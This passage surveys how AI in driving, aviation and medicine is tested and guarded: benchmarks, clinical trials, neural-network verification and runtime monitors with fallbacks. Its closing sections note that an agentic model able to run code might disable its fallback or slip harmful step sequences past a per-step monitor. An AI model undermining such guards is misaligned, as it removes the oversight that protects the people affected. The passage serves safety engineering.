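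These networks were small by today's standards and controlled only the steering, but the problem persists. Many later benchmarks score a planned path by its distance from the path the human took. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration could match the best systems on one such benchmark, nuScenes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a sign that such scores are fragile. In ordinary traffic, a car's current motion is a good guide to its next few seconds, so a model can score well without any data about the road. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that distance scores also penalise plans that differ from the human's but are just as good.

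### Simulating a few seconds

Newer offline scores look at what would happen if the car followed its plan. In the benchmark NAVSIM, a model plans once from recorded images, and a program then moves the car along the planned path for four seconds. Each item in the score lies between 0 and 1:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × safe time gap + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12.

A collision that is the car's fault can therefore reduce the whole score to zero. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the original version as an offline test, because the model gets no feedback and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. For example, the vehicles behind don't brake or swerve if the car cuts in sharply.

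Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage. Before any test begins, they generate artificial camera images from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, some to the side and some further ahead or behind. The model plans again from each of these positions. Its results count for more the closer the position lies to where its own first plan would have taken it. If *s*₁ is the first-stage score, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the second-stage scores and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights, which add up to 1, the final score is

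*s*₁ × (*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ).

This tests recovery from small deviations without a full simulation. Across 83 planners (the parts of driving systems that choose the path), distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. A one-stage simulated score had a correlation of 0.83 with it, and the two-stage score 0.89. But the simulator gave the planners perfect information about the objects around them, so these correlations apply to planning and not perception.

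Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight complete systems that had both a NAVSIM score and a score from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes on which other traffic reacts. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For seven systems scored by distance from the human's path, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, but their printed data give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither of these values is distinguishable from zero.

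The safety part of the NAVSIM score predicted closed-loop driving less well than the whole score did. The collision item had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, against 0.83 for progress. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so the item barely distinguishes them. The closed-loop score also rewards both finishing the route and avoiding crashes. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, though they also say that the protocol behind these scores counts speed separately. A better test of safety would compare the offline collision item with closed-loop collisions alone, which they don't report.

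A high rank correlation helps a developer choose between two systems, but the better one may still be far from safe. The best of the 15 systems Wang and colleagues looked at completed 71% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. The routes are deliberately difficult, but a life-critical system would need a far lower failure rate. Simulated driving also only approximates real driving, and its results depend on the simulator's physics and on how its other drivers behave.

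### Bigger models of the same design

The strongest evidence that offline scores can be trusted comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), its researchers trained a series of models of one design, increasing the computing power used for training. They then let the models drive in 30-second simulated scenarios, in which some of the other road users reacted. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. As training compute *C* increased, offline error fell, and the number of failures fell along a similar curve,

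failures = *aC*^*b* + *K*,

where *b* is negative and *K* is the number of failures that remain however large *C* becomes.

Waymo's researchers think earlier studies found weak correlations because they compared models that differed in many ways at once, such as design, size and training objective. Two models might have the same offline error for different reasons, and those reasons could matter a great deal once the car is moving. When models differ only in scale, fewer other factors can confound the comparison. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports that offline losses and closed-loop results both improved steadily as training data grew.

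But even when the design is fixed, offline gains don't always bring equal gains in driving. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also varied the amount of training data and found that offline error kept falling in a regular way while closed-loop driving did not improve as much. An offline gain is therefore reasonable evidence of better driving between two versions of one design, though developers still need to check it in closed loop, and much weaker evidence between different designs. Waymo's count also combines collisions with driving that is too timid or too bold, so a fall in the total need not mean an equal fall in collisions.

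### Mistakes that change what the car does

The same problem arises in perception, because most errors in detecting objects make no difference to what the car does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to save computation. Its method first runs a detector on a low-resolution image, then inserts imaginary objects at many positions and checks whether each would change the planner's action. It runs the detector again at high resolution only where an imaginary object would change the action or where an existing detection is the reason for the current one. On three sets of driving recordings, the method chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. The detector could have missed a good deal in the rest of the image without affecting the car. However, the action chosen with full high-resolution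 detection is not always the right one.

A standard detection score treats all these errors alike. If a detector places the back of a lorry two metres too far away or two metres too near, the error is the same size, but only the first could make the car brake too late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that measures whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The usual score, mean average precision, had a correlation of 0.70 with a simulated vehicle's collision rate, compared with 0.93 for a combined score that included the safety measure.

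Liao and colleagues also retrained an end-to-end driving model with a heavier penalty for errors on the near side of an object, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. Here improving the component did improve the system, probably because the engineers had first worked out which errors cause collisions.

### Night, rain and reflective strips

Average scores also don't show how performance differs between operating conditions. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five common types of detector only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in other conditions (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*).

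| Condition | Loss of average precision, compared with clear daytime |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% |
| Snow | 16–24% |
| Rain | 19–35% |
| Night | 50–63% |

The clear images came from a different collection than the others, so some of the loss could come from a change of place or camera. The fog images came from the same collection as the night images but caused almost no loss, which suggests that darkness is the main cause of the large drop. Losses for pedestrians at night ranged from 35% to 49%. They were larger for buses and trucks, but the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. A commercial detector would have had night images in its training data, so these figures measure the loss from leaving a condition out of training.

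The three detectors from the YOLO family gave accurate confidence values in every condition, meaning that boxes with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. This measure covers only the boxes a detector draws, so it leaves out pedestrians the detector misses entirely. A car that slows down when its detector is unsure would have no confidence value to act on for those pedestrians.

A developer also has to choose how confident the detector must be before the car acts on a detection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) found that a threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28–36% of them at night. The day and night images came from the same collection this time. Lowering the threshold brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable. The detector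 had not been trained specifically for driving, and a better one would make fewer errors, but the example shows why a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Testers can also test the whole car. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%.

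Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down for a dummy in black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. Under good street lighting, the Mazda had reduced its speed by 84% for the same clothes without strips. The testers found this fault only because someone thought of trying the strips. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips break up the human outline the systems look for. They also worry that standard test dummies encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy.

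Whole-car tests have recorded progress as well. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (American Automobile Association, 2025) reports that cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night tests, up from 0% in 2019. Results varied by model, and high-visibility clothing helped some cars but kept others from detecting the dummy at all. In everyday traffic, these braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025), so a system with serious gaps can still save lives. The Subaru's one collision in 53 trials is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the trials were independent, it only supports a claim that the collision rate is below about 9%, at 95% confidence.

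### Which hospital took the X-ray

In medicine, offline tests usually come first because nobody wants to try an unproven model on patients. These tests can mislead, since the test data may contain the same accidental cues as the training data. For example, in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34% of its images and the other in about 1%. A network could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from, and that alone was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia.

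They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Their network reached 0.93 on new images from the same two sources and 0.82 at a third hospital. Sorting patients by hospital system alone, without looking for pneumonia, gave 0.86 on the combined data.

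They then varied the cue. When they selected images so that pneumonia was equally common in both sources, the network did about as well at the third hospital as in the original test. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one source as in the other, the score on familiar data rose, but there was no such gain at the third hospital. More test images from the first two sources would only have made the misleading score more precise.

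### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had given hospitals AUC figures of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC in Michigan was 0.63.

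At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all those with sepsis. Clinicians were already treating many of the other sepsis patients or had noticed them without help. The 7% figure, which an AUC doesn't measure, matters most for the system because an alert can change the outcome only if staff haven't already acted.

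In October 2022 the news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic was changing its definition of when sepsis begins and making the model rely less on antibiotic orders. An antibiotic order predicts a sepsis diagnosis well, but a doctor who places one already suspects an infection. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

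Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), again using Michigan data and Epic's model. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. It seems to have learned largely from what clinicians were doing. An offline test can detect this, but only if the testers evaluate the model on the information available when its advice would have been useful.

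### A trial with 106,000 women

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because it compares what happens to patients with and without the AI. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast screening to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

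Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers that were found either at screening or before the next screening was due, compared with 73.8% without AI, and it caused no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

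The trial tested the model, the radiologists and the rule for dividing the work together. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of the AI's marks, because they paid closer attention to high-risk images, or because they saved time on easy ones. The trial cannot separate these effects, so it doesn't establish how well the AI would perform without radiologists or with less experienced ones. This hardly matters to a screening service that plans to work the same way. An offline test of the AI on stored mammograms could not have shown whether the service's radiologists would notice a mark, believe it and call the woman back.

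The two main results are also less independent than they appear. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, compared with 262 and 93 in the other group. Most of the rise in the detection rate therefore came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and only a little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better guide to what screening missed, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in them to an 18% increase.

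A larger trial could settle this, but interval cancers affect fewer than two in a thousand women, so a trial of the same design would need about 1.1 million participants to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. The dangerous failures of most life-critical systems are far rarer than interval cancers.

### When the advice is wrong

The trial's averages combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. Laboratory experiments can separate the two, as Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions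 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong category more than half the time. Treating the radiologist as an independent check on the AI would therefore be a serious mistake, because the AI's suggestion influences the radiologist and the two can fail together.

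Measuring the net effect of AI advice requires a comparison with people working without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), which tested 457 clinicians on the causes of breathing failure in written patient cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. A model deliberately biased, for example to always suspect pneumonia in patients over 80, lowered it by 11.3 points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on didn't help significantly, even though the highlights often fell on irrelevant areas.

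On these figures, if about one case in five came with biased advice, the harm would cancel the benefit of the normal advice in the other four. This proportion is only rough, because neither experiment involved real patients and both contained far more bad advice than a hospital would accept. In real screening, radiologists rarely see a cancer, and they may grow to trust an AI that has been right for months. It is hard to say whether this would make them more or less alert than in the experiment.

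A hospital can limit the damage by having the radiologist record a first opinion before seeing the AI's. That takes extra time, which would remove part of the saving that made the AI attractive. It also differs from how radiologists worked in the Swedish trial, so it would need its own evidence.

### New versions and new places

The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its full results were published three years later. It used one AI product, one manufacturer's mammography machines and radiologists from one region. A hospital elsewhere that buys the current version has a different model, different images and different readers. Repeating the trial for every update is not feasible, because each version would be obsolete before its results arrived.

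Offline tests can fill part of this gap. A hospital can run the old and new versions on its own stored images, compare the results by machine type and patient group, and look for cases that only the new version misses. Waymo's results give some reason to expect that, within one family of models, a better test score will mean better performance in use. But the average score can improve while the model does worse on one group of patients, and the hospital cannot test groups that are missing from its stored images. A small trial at the new site could then check whether readers respond to the new version as they did to the old one, for example whether they still overrule it when it is wrong.

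## What can be proved, and what a runtime guard adds

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, including ones nobody thought of, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody ran. For a learned component, engineers can try to prove something about the neural network itself, or they can leave the network unproved and add a runtime guard that is simple enough to prove or check thoroughly.

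### What a verifier checks

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network *N*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of unsafe outputs *S*. In the definition given in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), it tries to show that

for every input *x* in *X*, the output *N*(*x*) is not in *S*.

Take a network with only two neurons. Its input *x* is a car's position in its lane, from −1 (a metre left of centre) to 1 (a metre right of centre). The neurons compute

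*a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*),

and the output *y* = *a* + *b* is how much the car should slow down, in metres per second. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The verifier checks whole ranges of *x*, because testing even a million separate values would leave others in between unchecked. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* can't exceed 2. That bound is correct but too weak, because it allows for *a* and *b* both being large, which never happens. So the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, then *b* = 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, then *a* = 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. The claim therefore holds for every *x* in the range.

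In the worst case, each neuron of this kind doubles the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking nearly all of them. For instance, they don't need to split a neuron into two cases if the ranges show that its input is always positive or always negative. When a claim is false, a verifier can often find a counterexample, a specific input that violates the claim. On large networks, it may run out of time and leave the claim undecided.

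### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. In an early prototype, engineers replaced a two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons, receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a mistake between the simulated points.

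Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, listed ten properties these networks should have. One is that the network advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Proving this property took more than five hours, and proving another took two days. Seven of the ten properties held in every network for which their program finished.

Two properties failed. One required that "no conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program found violations in 35 networks, but the engineers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks favour repeating their previous advice. In effect, the formula was wrong. The other failure was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. The program ran out of time on the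 tenth property.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have held an annual competition for verifiers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results, which cover 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. An engineer who retrains these networks can therefore recheck all 186 within six hours, whereas a new version of a driving system may have to repeat most of its test miles.

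The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| What the network does | Parameters | Property holds | Property violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Recognises indoor objects when the camera moves slightly | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
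| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are not success rates, because whoever proposes a set of problems also chooses how hard it is. They do show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) states that methods of this kind could handle only few neurons or few changing inputs. Some of the proofs for VGG-16 go beyond this, because they allow every pixel to change.

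For the traffic signs, the property was that the network should give the same answer when no pixel changes by more than a set amount. In 36 of 45 problems, the tool found a changed image that the network classified differently. One of these networks had scored 96% on ordinary test images. The counterexamples are worst cases. Random noise on a real road might never produce one, but an attacker could create one deliberately.

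Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that classifies small photographs and was trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. It classified 84% of unaltered test images correctly, and for 66% a verifier could also prove that no change within that limit would alter the answer. When trained for changes of up to 8/255, the same design classified 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

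Verifiers are also programs, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main part of the competition. The winner gave one such answer and 3,164 correct ones. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof may not hold on real hardware when a result is close to a boundary. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that engineers don't have to trust a large verifier.

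### No formula for a pedestrian

ACAS Xu suits verification partly because its inputs are physical quantities, so a condition such as "near and approaching from the left" can be written as ranges for five numbers. A camera image consists of millions of brightness values, and a pedestrian can appear in an enormous number of ways. The National Academies say it is unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car. An exact formula for "there is a pedestrian" could itself be used as the detector, and there would be no need to train a network.

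Verifiers therefore usually try to prove something narrower, that the network's answer for one image labelled by a person stays the same under small changes. In the benchmark with the moving camera, some of the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. A proof about one picture of a pedestrian thus guarantees little about what the detector will do with the next frame.

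Verifying two networks together can get closer to a meaningful property. In one competition benchmark, the first network receives a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and generates a small picture of a car at that distance. The second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then checks whether the estimate is about right for every setting within a range. Of 21 such properties, the best tools proved eight, refuted 12 and left one undecided. These properties concern distance, which matters for safety, but a proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, so it doesn't apply to fog if that network never generates fog.

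### From the network to the aircraft

Even a perfect proof about the networks' advice does not prove that aircraft won't collide, because that also depends on how quickly the aircraft turns, how accurate its sensors are and what the other aircraft does. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice would prevent collisions.

Reachability analysis can check whether a neural network's advice could lead to a collision between aircraft. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and uses a verifier to find all the advice the network might give there. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could be a moment later and repeats the process. If none of these sets includes a collision, the system is safe under the calculation's assumptions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used this method to verify two simplified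 systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and a related design.

The assumptions are still about a model of flight. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a small drone under a neural-network controller. Its designers simplified the problem by replacing the drone's physics with another small network trained to approximate them. Two tools proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12, but a proof applies to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system before its learned components.

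A good deal can be proved about a controller with a few physical inputs and well-understood dynamics, but nobody can yet formally state the property that people care about in a car that drives by camera on public streets.

### An untrusted controller and a simple fallback

A runtime guard avoids the problem by asking less of the AI. Winther and Fredriksen describe a design for systems that have no independent safety function. It has three parts: the AI, a monitor and a fallback, which is an older controller that engineers already understand. In each control cycle, perhaps many times a second, the design works like this:

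1. The sensors measure the state of the system, such as its speed and position.
2. The monitor compares that state with a boundary, which engineers have set some way short of any unsafe state.
3. If the state is within the boundary, the AI controls the next cycle. Otherwise the fallback does.

The monitor checks what happens to the system rather than the AI's commands, so the AI can act in ways that look strange to its designers as long as the system stays within bounds.

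Winther and Fredriksen require evidence for three claims. First, the monitor detects when the system crosses the boundary and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe. Second, the fallback can keep the system safe from that point on. Third, neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail.

If the claims hold, the gain can be very large. Suppose that the AI takes the system across the boundary *k* times an hour and that the guard then fails with probability *q*. The rate of dangerous failures is

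*k* × *q*.

If *k* is one in 1,000 hours and *q* is one in 10,000, their product is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing the whole system for that rate would take 30 million failure-free hours. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 hours for the AI and 30,000 staged emergencies for the guard, which is feasible. The calculation holds only if *q* is the guard's failure probability in the situations that this particular AI creates. If low sun blinds the camera that both rely on, the guard may be much more likely to fail just when it is needed.

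### Braking in time

Suppose an AI is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback simply brakes as hard as it can. The monitor has to hand over while the car can still stop, so the boundary is a distance from the obstacle:

*d* = *v*(*T* + *t*) + *v*²/(2*a*).

Here *v* is the speed, *T* is the time between checks, *t* is the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* is the deceleration. With a check every 0.1 seconds, a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car travels up to 8.3 metres before it starts braking and 16.1 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore hand over at least 24.4 metres away.

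This assumes that the car keeps a steady speed until the brakes take effect, but nobody has proved that the AI will keep it steady. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s² for those 0.6 seconds, it needs 29.4 metres. A guard for an untrusted controller has to allow for the worst thing the controller could do before the handover is complete.

The second claim depends on the road's grip. If engineers set the boundary at 24.4 metres and rain reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 29 km/h, although the monitor and the brakes both worked as designed. Engineers must either have the guard measure the grip or set the boundary for poor grip, which makes the guard intervene earlier on dry roads too.

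The third claim is that the fallback is independent of the AI. The fallback may fail if it shares a computer with the AI and the AI uses up the processing time, or if its brake command has to pass through software that the AI can block. Winther and Fredriksen add that engineers must show the old controller is safe in its new role, where it takes over only near the boundary. A controller that has driven gently for years may never have had to recover a car that entered a bend too fast, so its good record doesn't show that it can.

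### Guards in service

Some guards have long service records, although they usually check a human controller. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that prevents crashes into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If it is almost too late for the pilot to pull up, the system rolls the wings level, climbs and then returns control. The air force credits it with saving several pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. These rescues show that a late, forceful intervention can work, but we can't estimate *q* from them without knowing the number of failures.

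The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to guard against, because it is mapped and doesn't move. Automatic emergency braking in cars is also a guard on a human controller, but it has to find hazards with sensors. The 27% fall in pedestrian crashes is useful evidence that guards help on real roads, although most of those crashes still happen.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the layers of control in nuclear plants. The ordinary control system runs the plant efficiently. A second system intervenes to keep the plant within safe limits while it continues to operate, and a third shuts the reactor down if the plant exceeds those limits. The safety argument relies on the third system, but the second is still valuable because it can prevent emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

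### Guards that have to see

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that work without AI from guards that need it. A guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a fixed block of airspace can work without AI, because a conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft and conventional guidance can turn it back, however badly the AI flies. A guard for a self-driving car needs AI because it has to know where the pedestrians are, and detecting pedestrians was the reason for using AI in the car.

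One compromise is a guard that uses radar or lidar and simple rules to brake for anything in the way. Engineers can check such a guard thoroughly, but it covers only some hazards, because many don't come from straight ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US classification of crashes with 37 categories. Simple guards also tend to brake unnecessarily, so the AI may have to avoid a manoeuvre it has correctly classified as safe because it would trigger the emergency brakes.

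A middle layer with its own AI can reduce this problem. Suppose the main system identifies a cardboard box ahead and plans to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A cautious middle layer would detect the obstruction earlier and change lanes. If it fails to, the car still has its emergency brakes, so the middle layer only needs to be reliable enough to make hard braking rare.

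A runtime guard helps much less if it uses the main system's list of surrounding objects. It can check the proposed path perfectly against that list and still approve a path that hits a pedestrian missing from it. To catch that error, the guard needs its own perception, preferably with different sensors.

A strict guard also makes the car drive more slowly. Suppose parked vans hide the pavement and a person might step out 15 metres ahead. By the formula above, with the same brakes and a steady speed, a car that must always be able to stop can drive at no more than 37 km/h. If the person might appear 10 metres ahead, the limit is 29 km/h. Most human drivers go faster than this on such streets and accept the risk. A company could program its guard to allow the same risk, but it would then have to say how often people step out, which is a statistical claim about the street that an engineer can't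 prove.

### When different models make the same mistake

Suppose a car has two detectors and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If one detector also misses 5% of the pedestrians that the other misses, both will miss five pedestrians in a million. That is 500 times the rate of one in 100 million found by multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes that the detectors' misses are independent.

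The tests in the previous section include measured examples of common-cause failure. The Honda and the Mazda both failed with reflective strips, so neither company's system would have been a useful check on the other in that condition. The Subaru would have been a much better check. The five types of detector that Mahin and colleagues trained on daytime scenes all did badly at night. The common cause there was the training data, and changing the network design didn't remove it.

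Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combining different models usually improves reliability, but they argue that nobody can establish by how much when the target is very strict. Measuring how often the models fail together takes as long as testing a single one, as it does for programs written by separate teams, and new kinds of hard scene keep appearing. They conclude that tests can justify modest confidence in independence, enough for a middle layer but not for the last line of defence.

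Different sensors, such as a camera and a lidar, probably provide more independence than different networks, but heavy snow can impair both sensors.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Many guards also depend on a detector that reports when the system has left its design domain or encountered something new. To train a detector for the edge of the domain, the National Academies suggest collecting examples of all the ways a system could leave it. For a car approved for clear days, these examples would include dusk, drizzle, light fog and a dirty lens. The Academies recommend that separate teams specify and collect the test examples, because cases that one team overlooks may then appear in another's data.

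Engineers must then decide how sensitive the detector should be. A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly raises the alarm for one in 1,000 would produce 36 false alarms an hour. To average only one false alarm in 100 hours, it could be wrong about just one image in 3.6 million. Engineers can make it wait until ten images in a row look strange, which removes scattered false alarms. But this delays the alarm by a second, and a harmless scene that looks strange for several seconds will still set it off.

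Even when the alarm is correct, the fallback has to act in conditions the main system wasn't designed for. A car that detects sudden fog has to find the edge of the road in that fog and avoid stopping where the next driver can't see it.

### Nowhere to stop

Braking works as a fallback because it is brief. Suppose a fallback fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour while it is in control. If it has to stop a car in three seconds, the chance that it fails during that time is about eight in a billion. If it has to fly an aircraft for three hours to the nearest airport, the chance is three in 100,000, which is 3,600 times higher.

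The fallback for an aircraft also has to do much more, including navigating, dealing with weather and landing, so it can't be a few lines of code that engineers can check quickly. A conventional autopilot can take over some of this work, and airliners have two trained pilots. If a large aircraft relied on AI for tasks that no conventional system can do, it would need a second way of doing them. If that also used AI, the aircraft would have no fallback that engineers fully understand.

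Some medical devices raise the same difficulty. Switching off an infusion pump may be safe for one patient and fatal for another. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even a nuclear shutdown can be complicated, with automatic systems only starting the process and expert operators having to complete it.

### When a general-purpose model does most of the work

Runtime guards are easiest to build when the AI has one task. If a model outputs only an insulin dose, a conventional program can enforce a maximum. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, might read the patient's record, write a treatment plan and send orders to other software, so there is no single number to limit. To detect that the plan fails to account for an allergy, the guard would have to interpret both the record and the plan. It would probably need to use a language model itself, which might have the same weaknesses.

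Bloomfield and Rushby observe that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can list the hazards and work out how dependable each part has to be. A general-purpose model may do almost any office task, and for many of these tasks it is hard even to specify a correct result. Further training makes harmful outputs less common, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to leave a huge number of defects, each of them rare.

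Proof offers little help at this scale. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs that are 20 fragments long. In the worst case, a verifier that treats the model as a black box would have to try them all. Verifiers that use the network's internal structure can do better, but they still need a precise description of which inputs matter and which outputs are unsafe.

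Models that act over many steps are even harder to guard. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors can accumulate from step to step and that some actions are irreversible. A monitor that approves each step separately may miss a harmful sequence. Winther and Fredriksen's third claim also becomes harder to support, because a model that can run code and change settings might disable the fallback, even by accident. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed four areas (power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks) and found that formal verification and runtime monitoring remain poorly integrated in all of them.

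End-to-end driving raises a related problem, even though driving is a specific task. In a conventional design, a guard can at least compare the main system's list of objects with its own. An end-to-end network may produce no such list, so the guard has to build its whole picture of the street independently and can check only the resulting path.

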